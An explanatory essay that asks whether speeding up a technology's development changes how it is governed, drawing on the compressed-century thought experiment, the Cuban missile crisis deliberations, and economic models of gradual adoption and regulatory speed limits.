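# Does compressing the development of a transformative technology change how it is governed?

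## What it means to compress a technology's development

Technologies take very different lengths of time to go from idea to use. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria, but penicillin reached large numbers of patients only during the Second World War, some fifteen years later. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, less than seven years later. A society with fifty years to get used to an invention may make different rules for it than a society with five, because people have longer to notice what it does and argue about it.

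The *development interval* is the time between the recognition that a technology is possible and its first consequential use. *Compression* means shortening that interval, so compression by a factor of ten turns ten years into one. A *governance choice* is a decision by a government, developer or profession on whether, when, how or under what rules to build or use a technology. The *decision window* is the time between learning that a choice must be made and the point at which it is no longer open. The window and the interval can differ in length. A president who first hears of a weapon when it is finished has a short window even if engineers spent years building it, while a profession that foresees a technique a decade ahead has a long one, even if the laboratory work then takes months.

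Scholars disagree about how much timing matters to choices of this kind. Some explain events by structural forces, such as the balance of power or the interests of large institutions, and expect much the same outcome whatever the details. Others think small changes can alter the outcome. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), the political scientist Jack Levy observed that the two camps often study the same case and reach opposite conclusions. This disagreement is often confused with a separate one over whether faster progress is good for people.

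### A century in ten years

The best-known recent case for worrying about compression is a thought experiment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925, to illustrate their forecast that AI will soon speed up research on this scale.

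In the compressed century, an event's date is the start of 1925 plus a tenth of the time from then to the event. The moon landing of July 1969 came about 44.5 years after the start of 1925, so it moves to the middle of 1929. The six years of the Second World War shrink to about seven months. The US Army set up the engineering district for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, on 13 August 1942, 1,089 days before the bombing of Hiroshima. In the compressed century, the project begins in October 1926 and the bombing follows about 109 days later. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, shrinks from 13 days to about 31 hours.

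MacAskill and Moorhouse put around 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first test of an atomic bomb if development were compressed tenfold, but the figure should be 240. Hahn and Strassmann had their decisive result by about 19 December 1938, and the test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, 2,401 days later. The 200-day figure would be right only if the count began in early 1940. The argument still holds, since anyone who thinks 200 days is too short for a society to come to terms with nuclear weapons would think the same of 240.

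MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such a pace would have changed people's decisions. They quote Robert Kennedy's later judgement that a 24-hour deadline in the Cuban crisis would have led to a riskier course. But they go on to explain that their conclusion does not follow from a shorter timeline alone.

### Why the argument needs uneven speed

Under *uniform acceleration*, everything speeds up by the same factor, including human thought. If the speed-up were tenfold, President Kennedy's advisers would have had 31 hours, but they would have read, talked and changed their minds ten times as fast, and would have reached the same view in the same way. Only the dates would change, and nobody inside the world could tell, because clocks and people would speed up together. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill called it a philosophical question whether such a speed-up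 would even be a meaningful difference.

The claim that compression alters choices therefore depends on *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up more than the people and institutions that decide about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would happen, because it is hard to speed up human beings, their conversations or their learning. Many institutions also keep fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster laboratory work would not shorten that notice period.

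Their second thought experiment isolates the asymmetry better than the first. Technology develops from 1925 to 2025 at its real pace, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes. The inventions arrive on their historical dates, but people have a tenth of the time to understand them, just as they would if technology developed ten times as fast.

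A small calculation shows why. Say that a technical step takes *T* months, and that one full round of deliberation about it, with the reading, consulting, arguing and voting, takes *D* months. People can then complete *T*/*D* rounds per step. Now let technology speed up by a factor *k* and deciding by a factor *h*. The step takes *T*/*k* months and the round takes *D*/*h*, so the number of rounds per step becomes

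(*T*/*k*) ÷ (*D*/*h*) = (*T*/*D*) × (*h*/*k*).

If technical development speeds up by a factor of *k* and deliberation by a factor of *h*, the amount of deliberation per technical step shrinks by a factor of *k*/*h*. If a step takes five years and a round of deliberation takes six months, people have ten rounds per step. If only development becomes ten times faster (*k* = 10, *h* = 1), they have one. If they also learn to decide twice as fast (*h* = 2), they have two. In the uniform case, where both become ten times faster, they have ten again. The drowsy population also has one round per step, because its technology develops at the original pace but its people deliberate ten times more slowly (*k* = 1, *h* = 1/10).

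The same compression can be harmless in one case and ruinous in another, because the starting value of *T*/*D* matters as much as the acceleration. Regulators who were already behind a technology have less time to spare. If development becomes five times faster, a legislature that had time for fifty rounds of debate still has time for ten, and may lose very little. One that had time for only two now has time for less than half a round, so the technology is in use before the first debate ends.

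Longer working hours may not raise *h* by much. Rob Wiblin, interviewing MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, asked whether Congress could sit 24 hours a day, with members cycling in and out. MacAskill thought this might add working hours but would come nowhere near what was needed, and Wiblin added that getting agreement to do it would itself be slow. Amdahl's law, from computing, describes this kind of limit in general terms. If a share *s* of a job cannot go faster, the whole job can never run more than 1/*s* times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, applies the law to research: if a tenth of scientific labour consists of insights that each depend on the one before, unlimited speed in the other nine tenths gives a speed-up of only about ten times.

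The law also applies to decisions. If particular people must spend half of a decision's time reading, conferring and consenting at human speed, *h* cannot exceed 2, however much help they have with the rest. A tenfold *k* then leaves at least a fivefold squeeze. (The half is only an illustration; nobody has measured it.) But *k* is also limited, and the limit varies by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than drug development or particle physics, where slow or expensive experiments limit progress. The squeeze could be mild in such fields.

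The ratio is an accounting identity that leaves out a good deal. It assumes deliberation starts when the technical step does, though people can prepare years ahead. It also holds *h* fixed, though a government that feels an emergency may drop its other business and decide faster than it ever has. And it counts rounds of deliberation without measuring their value. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that less time and more pressure raise the odds of a major fumble. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave and needs evidence from cases.

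### Three ways to change a timeline

The question "What if the technology had come faster?" can mean at least three things, which have different consequences. The atomic bomb is a convenient example. The dates below are only arithmetic, not claims that events could easily have happened then.

| Change | Discovery of fission | First test | Development interval | World into which the bomb arrives |
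|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual history) | December 1938 | July 1945 | 6.6 years | Germany defeated, Japan still fighting |
| Same start, earlier finish | December 1938 | April 1942 | 3.3 years | Germany and Japan both undefeated |
| Later start, same finish | April 1942 | July 1945 | 3.3 years | As in actual history |
| Same duration, earlier date | December 1934 | July 1941 | 6.6 years | United States not yet at war |

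Most people who talk of compression mean an earlier finish, but that is the worst of these changes for testing whether haste matters. It reduces the time to think, but it also means the bomb arrives at a different stage of the war. If leaders in April 1942 had chosen differently, the reason might have been the shorter interval or the fact that Germany was still undefeated. A later start with the same finish comes closer to isolating the effect of time, although a government that learns of fission during a war is in a different frame of mind from one that learns of it in peacetime. Moving the start and finish together changes the circumstances without changing the time to think.

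Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the value of humanity's condition over time as a curve *v*(*t*) and distinguishes two ways of changing it. An *advancement* shifts the future part of the curve earlier by a fixed amount δ, giving *v*(*t* + δ). A *speed-up* compresses it by a factor γ, giving *v*(γ*t*). With a speed-up of one per cent, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so the lead keeps growing, whereas an advancement of one year stays at one year. Ord, a philosopher, also points out that if a speed-up was going to happen anyway, whoever causes it early has only brought it forward. He is writing about civilisation as a whole, but the point also applies to single technologies. Anyone who credits a crash programme with compressing a technology's development has to ask whether somebody else would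 soon have launched a similar programme.

### What a counterfactual has to specify

All of these are *counterfactuals*, claims about what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Many historians distrust them as parlour games. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, replied that they differ from ordinary historical arguments only in degree, since historians rarely have direct proof of motive either and must infer it from a person's known aims and constraints. That seems right, but it means a counterfactual needs as much support as any other historical claim.

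Levy says that a counterfactual must state what changes (the antecedent), what would then have been different (the consequent), and the causal path from one to the other. "If the bomb had come sooner, history would have been different" fails because it doesn't specify how much sooner, by what means, or which decision would have changed. The change should be small and easy to imagine, which Levy calls a minimal rewrite. It must also be consistent with everything else the counterfactual assumes, a requirement known as cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel broke this rule when he imagined an America without railways but with early motor cars, because the technology behind the car would also have made railways possible. Levy also prefers short causal chains to long ones. A claim about a decision some weeks after the change is much safer than a claim about the following forty years.

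The compressed century that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine is a weak counterfactual because its assumptions conflict. Wars, treaties, new constitutions and the development of transistors all happen ten times as fast, but the people negotiating the treaties think no faster than before. It is what Levy and Lebow call a miracle counterfactual, which needs no account of how the imagined world could have come about. Such counterfactuals are useful for working out what an idea implies, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use theirs in that way, but it is not evidence that people would have decided anything differently in a faster twentieth century.

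A well-constructed counterfactual may also show that the outcome would have been the same. Levy cites Frank Harvey's study of the Iraq War, which concluded that Al Gore would probably also have invaded if he had won the presidency in 2000. Even if one event is removed, a later one can lead to the same result. Many people blame the attack on an American base at Pleiku for the escalation in Vietnam, but McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, compared it to a streetcar, because another would come along soon. With a longer development interval, the same people might likewise face the same choice a year later and make the same decision.

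The wording of the question also affects the answer. Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. Logically the answers should match, but the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when they considered the violent endings. Someone who looks for ways more time could have changed a decision should therefore expect to find more of them than someone who asks why the decision came out as it did.

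### Different choices and worse choices

Even firm evidence that compression changes choices would not show whether it makes them worse. A government in a hurry might skip a useful consultation, but it might also avoid a year of lobbying for bad policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are not arguing that faster progress is worse than progress at the usual pace, only that it brings distinctive challenges. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill went further, saying that he expects the coming acceleration to be too fast and would recommend slowing it.

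Part of the disagreement is over which of two kinds of risk is greater. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, distinguishes state risk, which comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, from step risk, which comes from the transition to a new one. State risk builds up over time, so a high state risk is a reason to hurry. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks the state risk of the world before advanced AI is low compared with the step risk of AI itself, and so considers fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

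Even uniform acceleration, which changes no choices, can be harmful. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines every kind of progress happening a year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, perhaps much higher, quality. But if progress causes the end, for instance through a future weapon, the end also comes a year earlier, and people lose a year without gaining one.

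## Less time to weigh options: the Cuban missile crisis

The best-known evidence that having more time to deliberate can change a decision comes from October 1962. On Sunday 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in western Cuba. President John Kennedy heard the news on Tuesday morning and spent most of a week secretly consulting about fifteen advisers, later known as the ExComm (Executive Committee of the National Security Council). Most of them favoured bombing the sites at first. On 22 October Kennedy instead announced a naval quarantine, a blockade meant to stop only ships carrying offensive weapons.

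Both Kennedy brothers later said that a shorter deadline would have led to a different decision. In a December 1962 broadcast, transcribed in the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), the president said that his advisers had often changed their views over five or six days. If he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, he said, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did."

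Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, went further in *Thirteen Days: A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He thought a 24-hour deadline would have brought "far greater risks", a judgement MacAskill and Moorhouse quote. The president had named only time as a condition, but his brother thought it mattered just as much that the group could work without publicity. He also wrote that time was not enough without advisers who disagreed with each other. The Bay of Pigs is a reason to take that seriously. The government spent about a year planning the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, and the president recalled in his interview that his advisers had backed it unanimously.

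### From an air strike to a quarantine

The president secretly taped many of the meetings, so historians can check these memories against recordings. The first meeting began at 11:45 on Tuesday 16 October. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, described two broad options, a quick strike or a warning to America's allies and to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued that any strike would also have to hit airfields and aircraft, and might kill two or three thousand Cubans. The president said towards the end, according to the transcript published by the JFK Library, "We're certainly going to do number one", meaning that the United States would bomb the missiles. He left open whether it would bomb anything else or invade.

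The group met again that evening. In the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, McNamara suggests a blockade with open surveillance of the island as a course between diplomacy and attack, but admits that it has major defects. He also complains that nobody has properly considered what would follow any of the options, and asks what kind of world they would live in after striking Cuba.

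On Wednesday the president kept a campaign engagement in Connecticut while his advisers argued at the State Department, and several wrote him short papers overnight. By Thursday morning analysts had found sites for longer-range missiles, which could hit almost anywhere in the continental United States. This made some people more warlike. Naftali and Zelikow (2001) report in *The Presidential Recordings* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, now unanimously wanted a full invasion. Yet around midnight the president said in a dictated note that opinion had switched during the day from a first strike to a blockade, which would begin on Sunday night.

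| Adviser | Tuesday 16 October | Thursday 18 October |
|---|---|---|
| John Kennedy, president | Expects at least to bomb the missiles | Considers a weekend strike in the morning; records a consensus for a blockade at midnight |
| Robert McNamara, secretary of defense | Wants any strike to come before the missiles are ready; suggests a blockade | Begins by saying that only a full invasion makes military sense; ends the meeting leaning towards a blockade |
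| Robert Kennedy, attorney general | Asks whether to "get it over with" | Objects to a surprise attack on a small country |
| Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Wants a large air strike; opposes invasion for now | Thinks an invasion will be necessary |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | Sees political advantages in a small strike | Argues for taking no action |

The extra days did not make everyone more cautious. Taylor came to favor greater force because of the new photographs, while Bundy came to favor doing nothing, a milder course than the blockade. If the president had faced a deadline on Thursday morning, he might have ordered a larger attack than he would have on Tuesday.

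The advisers began arguing again on Friday. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, they then split into groups, one for the blockade and one for an attack. Each group wrote a full plan, including a draft of the president's speech, and then criticised the other's. When the National Security Council met on Saturday, McNamara told the president that his advisers still disagreed and had drafted alternative plans, according to *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026), an online copy of the official record. The president chose the blockade that afternoon.

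### Why there was time to deliberate

Kennedy had several days to weigh his options because the missiles were not ready to fire. McNamara said on the first morning that any strike had to come before the missiles were ready. He doubted that, once they were, American aircraft could destroy them all before someone launched one, and he did not know how firmly Moscow controlled the warheads.

Estimates of how soon the missiles would be ready varied. The political scientist Alexander George, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, puts the intelligence estimate at about ten days. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* show that an intelligence officer warned the Joint Chiefs that Tuesday morning that an all-out effort could make the missiles operational within 24 hours. That evening, Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, told the president that the whole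 complex could be ready within two weeks, but that a single missile might be ready much sooner.

Secrecy set another limit. If the news got out, the public would demand action and the Soviet Union would know that the Americans had found the sites. McNamara guessed that the secret would last about a week, and the president spoke of two or three days. If *D* is the day the president learned of the missiles, *R* the day they would be ready and *L* the day the secret would leak, the time for quiet deliberation was

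*W* = min(*R*, *L*) − *D*.

With *D* on 16 October, *L* around 23 October and *R* around 26 October, *W* is seven days. On these estimates, the president would have lost secrecy before he lost the chance to strike first, which supports his brother's emphasis on secrecy. By the weekend, reporters had begun to sense a crisis, and the president had to ask several newspapers to hold back what they knew.

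Faster deployment could still have left the president no time to weigh options. Carter thought the work had probably started in early September. If it began on 1 September and would have finished on 26 October, it needed 55 days, and the president learned of it on day 45. If the Soviet crews had worked 20 per cent faster, they would have finished after about 46 days and left him roughly one day. If they had worked 25 per cent faster, the missiles would have been ready before he saw a photograph. These dates are rough, and faster construction might have attracted attention sooner. But when discovery comes late, even a modestly faster technical schedule can eliminate most of the time available for a decision.

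The time available also depended on the kind of missile. Carter described the first ones as mobile field weapons, designed for crews to set up and fire within six hours. The longer-range missiles needed fixed launch sites, which Taylor said took the Soviet Union about six months to build at home. Better detection would also have given the president more time. George notes that on 10 September senior officials decided to avoid flying over western Cuba, and only later reversed this. An earlier flight might have gained as many days as slower Soviet construction would have.

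### What the extra days did

Taylor had mentioned a blockade on Tuesday morning as an addition to bombing, and McNamara had offered it that evening as an alternative, but nobody had yet worked out a version the president could use. On Thursday several advisers assumed that a blockade required declaring war on Cuba. The president replied that declaring war made no sense unless he also meant to invade. Rusk pointed out that the Rio Treaty, a defence pact among the American states, might provide a legal basis without a declaration. Later that day Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, suggested calling the blockade a "defensive quarantine". By midnight the president had a plan for a limited blockade that required no declaration of war and that he could tighten later.

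The delay also gave people time to object to a surprise attack. Carter said on Tuesday evening that the comparison with Pearl Harbor frightened him. George Ball, the under secretary of state, developed the point in a paper on Wednesday night, recalling that the United States had tried Japanese leaders as war criminals for their surprise attack. When Ball repeated the argument on Thursday, Robert Kennedy backed him, saying such an attack on a small country would be "a hell of a burden to carry". Ball wanted to give Khrushchev 24 hours' warning, even if it was unlikely to work. But a warning might let the Soviet crews hide the missiles or get them ready, so meeting the moral objection weakened the military case for an air strike.

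The estimated size of the strike also grew with further study. On Tuesday McNamara thought hitting the missiles alone would take at least 50 to 100 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). By Thursday new photographs had added targets, and he expected a plan for 100 sorties against missiles and bombers to grow to 200. Even then he doubted the United States could stop there. The plan he later described to the president began with 500 sorties against missiles, airfields, ports and guns.

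Taylor had told the president on the first morning that no strike would destroy every missile, but this fact mattered more by the end of the week. The main objection to the blockade was that it would leave the missiles in place. On Sunday General Walter Sweeney, who was in charge of planning the air strike, told the president that even a major surprise attack might miss some of them. Robert Kennedy thought this removed his brother's last doubts, because neither course could guarantee success.

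The advisers also had longer to think about what Khrushchev would do next. McNamara estimated on Thursday that bombing would kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens, and he expected a strong response. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, considered those deaths the best argument against a strike. He preferred a blockade because it would make it easier for Khrushchev to back down. The president feared that the Soviet Union would seize West Berlin, where American troops were stationed, and Taylor accepted that this could lead to nuclear war.

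### Did time make the difference?

Elizabeth Cohn (1992) argued in *President Kennedy's Decision to Impose a Blockade in the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy settled on the blockade early and used later meetings to build agreement around it. If so, he needed much less time to decide than he claimed.

The recordings make it unlikely that the president decided very early. On Thursday morning he was still asking what a blockade would do about the missiles already in Cuba. He also sketched a plan to announce their existence on Friday and bomb them on Saturday. Nothing he said suggests that he had made up his mind, though he could have been testing his advisers.

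Cohn's account fits the days after Thursday much better. Robert Kennedy wrote that his brother was "not at all satisfied" that night and sent the group back to deliberate. Yet the president's own midnight note already records a consensus, a starting date and a plan to keep giving speeches to avoid suspicion. The main change therefore took about 60 hours, not five or six days. That is still more than twice the 24 hours in the Kennedys' counterfactual, and about twice as long as the whole crisis would last in the compressed century. Much of the remaining time went to winning over doubters and preparing allies. This was also valuable, since the Organization of American States voted unanimously the day after the announcement to support the quarantine.

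Both brothers had reasons to present the decision as careful. The president was speaking after a success, and several members of Congress had wanted him to attack. In his memoir, Robert Kennedy recalls passing his brother a note on the first day that compared the plans for an air strike to Pearl Harbor. On the recording from that evening, he asks whether the United States should accept its losses and go to war, and whether it could find a pretext, like the sinking of the battleship *Maine* before the Spanish-American War. The memoir flatters him, but the tape is better evidence for his argument because he was one of the people who changed their minds.

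The congressional leaders, whom the president briefed on Monday just before his broadcast, provide a rough comparison. Several called for an attack or an invasion. He told his brother that this was much like the ExComm's own first reaction, and he said in December that five days of discussion would probably have changed their minds. But they also differed from his advisers because they did not have to give the order and some had spent weeks demanding tougher action on Cuba. The Joint Chiefs had the same week as everyone else and still wanted an attack at the end of it. So did Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. According to George, Acheson still believed in 1969 that bombing had been the right choice and that the president had simply been lucky.

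Acheson had a point about luck, because the blockade prolonged a dangerous situation while work on the missile sites continued. A recording in the Miller Center's *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council* (2023) shows that by 26 October the president had concluded that the quarantine would not remove the missiles, and that he would have to trade something for their removal or take them by force. The next day a Soviet-made missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Almost all the advisers at first wanted to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the following morning, but the president held them back.

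That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the missile bases if the Soviet Union did not. He added that he expected American missiles to leave Turkey soon after the crisis. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw on 28 October. George thinks we cannot know whether the president would have ordered a strike if Khrushchev had refused. The slower decision therefore carried risks too, and the peaceful ending does not prove it was safer. But deciding slowly did give both governments time to reach a settlement, which would have been much harder once American bombs had killed Soviet soldiers.

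A choice forced on 16 or 17 October would probably have been an air strike. The president was leaning that way, most of his advisers agreed, and no one had yet developed a workable plan for a blockade. The counterfactual is also modest, since it changes only the deadline and concerns a decision a few days later. But the decision might not have been final. McNamara said on Tuesday evening that a properly planned strike could not happen before Saturday, because the air force needed new photographs and time to brief its pilots. Even a president who decided on Wednesday to bomb might have had three days to change his mind, unless he felt he had to attack with whatever was ready.

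### Experiments on time pressure

Laboratory experiments can directly compare people who are hurried with people who are not, although usually for decisions made in seconds. In *Time Is Money*, Kocher and Sutter (2006) had groups play a game in which each person tries to guess a number close to a set fraction of the group's average guess. People with more time earned more and reached the game's theoretical solution sooner. But when the experimenters rewarded speed, people under the tighter time limit decided even faster, and their choices were no worse.

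Skill can also reduce the effect of time pressure on decisions. *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess* (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) compared tournament games with blitz games, in which players have only a few seconds for each move. Playing fast lowered the quality of weaker players' moves more than that of masters' moves. Chess masters have seen thousands of similar positions and can often recognise a good move at once. Nobody in the ExComm had that kind of practice with nuclear confrontations, so there is less reason to trust their first reactions.

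Other research has found no average effect of time pressure on what people choose. An earlier study had found that people put more money into a shared pot when they were hurried. In a *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) tested this in 21 laboratories with more than 3,500 participants. They told some people to decide within ten seconds how much to give, and others to wait at least ten seconds. The two groups' average contributions differed by less than half a percentage point. Many people in the hurried group missed the deadline, which weakened the test, but the result is a reason not to assume that a shorter deadline must change a decision.

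The experiments offer only limited guidance on the crisis, because someone with ten extra seconds can think a little more but cannot commission new photographs, consult a lawyer or read a colleague's objections. The ExComm did all of these things, and they seem to have mattered more than thinking longer about the same facts.

The crisis also differs from the development of a new technology. The president was responding to weapons that another country had already built and shipped. He knew roughly what they could do, and he had publicly warned in September that he would not accept them in Cuba. People deciding whether to develop something new often know far less about its effects, but they may have years to decide. They may also have spent money and staked their careers on finishing it. A few more days helped the president choose how to remove the missiles. They had no bearing on whether anyone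 should have built such missiles, and a longer development period might not have changed that decision.

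## Less time to learn about harms

People may discover the harms of a new technology only after millions already depend on it. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases did not burn and were not poisonous. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. By then, people all over the world had them in refrigerators and spray cans.

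David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, changing it is cheap, but nobody can foresee the harm that would justify a change. By the time the harm is obvious, firms and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma is related to the pacing problem, the tendency of laws to fall behind the technologies they govern, but even a regulator who could pass a law overnight would face it, because they would not know what the law should forbid.

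There may be a period when people know enough about a technology's harms to act and the technology is still easy to change. If people take *K* years to understand the harms and the technology becomes hard to change after *C* years, this period lasts *C* − *K* years. For example, if *K* is 12 and *C* is 20, it lasts eight years.

The effect of compression depends on how people learn about the harms. *Learning by doing* means finding out about a technology's effects by developing or deploying it further. *Learning by waiting* means finding out as time passes, without using the technology more, because slow illnesses appear, researchers finish their studies and other sciences advance. Suppose the technology now spreads twice as fast, so that change becomes expensive after ten years instead of 20. If people learn only by doing, they understand the harms after six years and have four years left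 to act. If they learn only by waiting, they still need 12 years, so they understand the harms two years after change has become expensive.

Collingridge advised developing technologies in small steps, at a pace that matches human learning, and preferring designs that people can change later. For AI, Winter and Bullock instead argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build up their expertise early, because those that start only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

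### How long to wait for a warning

A small example shows how much learning a shorter interval can remove. Suppose a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, warnings appear at a rate of 0.3 a year, so the first takes a little over three years on average. If it is harmless, there are no false alarms. Allowing it brings a gain of 1 if it is harmless and a loss of 10 if it is harmful. A regulator who must decide once and for all should allow it only if the probability of harm, *q*, satisfies

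1 − *q* > 10*q*,

which means that *q* must be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

At the start *q* is 20 per cent, which is too high. But a quiet year is evidence of safety, because a harmful technology might have produced a warning in that time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of harm after *t* quiet years, with warnings at a rate of *λ* a year, is

*q*(*t*) = 0.2e^(−*λt*) ÷ (0.2e^(−*λt*) + 0.8).

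It falls to 1/11 after about three years. The regulator can approve the technology with some confidence if six years of development pass without a warning, but the absence of a warning over 0.6 years is very little evidence that the technology is safe.

| | Six years of development | 0.6 years, testing at the old pace | 0.6 years, testing five times faster | 0.6 years, testing ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
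| Rate multiplied by time (*λt*) | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Chance that a harmful technology has produced a warning | 83% | 16% | 59% | 83% |
| Probability of harm if there has been no warning | 4% | 17% | 9.2% | 4% |
| Best decision on completion | Allow | Wait | Wait a little longer | Allow |

The regulator's choice depends only on the product *λt*. If testing speeds up as much as development, the regulator knows as much when development ends as it would have without the compression and makes the same choice, as expected under uniform acceleration. In this example, testing only has to speed up slightly more than fivefold to justify approval after a tenfold compression, because the original six years were about twice as long as necessary.

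Spending more money can't speed up some tests. If an illness takes at least two years to develop after exposure, a trial lasting 0.6 years will not detect it, even with a million volunteers, so the probability of harm stays at 20 per cent.

Compression also changes the value of the common rule of thumb to go ahead unless there is evidence of harm. After six years of development, that rule has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.33 = 0.47. After 0.6 years, its expected value is 0.8 − 1.67 = −0.87, which is worse than banning the technology outright. A regulator who kept using a rule that had always worked would do a good deal of damage.

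An ideal regulator would wait until at least the three-year mark, and perhaps longer, since more evidence is useful even after the technology becomes worth allowing. When development takes six years, this evidence builds up while engineers are still working, so nobody has to hold anything back. But if development takes only 0.6 years, someone has to keep a finished product off the market for about two and a half years with no sign that anything is wrong.

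### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

The example has a single yes-or-no decision, but most technologies spread gradually, and a government can allow some uses before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, in which people discover that the new technology does serious damage and some sectors already using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the new technology. In the model, people can therefore learn about the risk only by waiting.

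Let *O* and *N* be what a sector can produce with the old and new technologies, and *g* and *G* the rates at which the two improve. In slightly simplified form, a sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *G*)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which equals the old technology's future output plus damage of *δ* times the new technology's output, minus the new technology's output. The discount rate *ρ* converts future amounts into present ones.

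Adoption should be gradual because sectors pass this test at different times. The sectors where the new technology could do the least damage adopt it first. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and the technology's advantage over the old one grows, so more sectors follow. If every sector switched at once, a disaster would leave many of them unable to switch back.

A technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, for two reasons. Its damage grows with its power, so being unable to abandon it becomes more harmful. A short delay also sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Both effects appear in the last term of the bracket. As *G* approaches *ρ*, that term becomes very large and adoption falls to zero.

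To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a one-in-two chance of being stuck with the new technology. They also assume that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

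Under their formula, a faster-improving technology calls for an earlier start but a much longer rollout. With these numbers, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years, but the slower one only after about 18, because the slower one's advantage is at first too small to justify any risk. The slower one catches up at around year 22, and by year 40 it should have reached more than three quarters of sectors, against about 30 per cent for the faster one.

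The result depends on the assumption that damage exceeds the new technology's output (*δ* above 1). If damage is smaller, the last term in the bracket becomes negative, and faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. That assumption fits a technology that people would regret having adopted at all, but most people would still choose to keep many harmful technologies, such as cars.

Acemoglu and Lensman speed up the technology but not the pace of learning. If all the yearly rates in the formula double, including the discount rate, the economy follows exactly the same path in half the time. Their case for caution therefore depends on the technology speeding up more than learning does.

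### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In practice people learn both by waiting and by doing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in a model where a firm chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology, if at all, and can't scale back down. Information grows with scale and with time, and some facts need both. For example, a side effect might become visible only after many people have used a product and several years have passed.

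Because scaling up is irreversible, holding back has what economists call option value. A firm that stays small this year can still stop at a small scale if evidence of harm emerges next year. The drawback is a year of lost benefits if the technology turns out to be good.

The firm's interests also differ from society's. It may capture an unusually large share of the gains or suffer less of the harm, so it is more willing to take risks. It may also know things that the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however willing it is to take risks. They consider taxes of every form and outright limits.

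The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it were making the decision with only its own information, and forbids the firm to go beyond that level. Below the limit, the firm can choose any level and pays nothing. The limit rises after good news and can stop rising after bad news.

Their first theorem is that no other policy offers a better guarantee than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing extra, no policy can do better than the regulator running the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee a better outcome than that. The speed limit always does at least as well, because the firm can depart from the regulator's preferred path only by going slower. A firm that likes risk more than society does will slow down only when it has a good reason, such as private bad news or the prospect of learning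 something important soon, and society benefits from that caution too.

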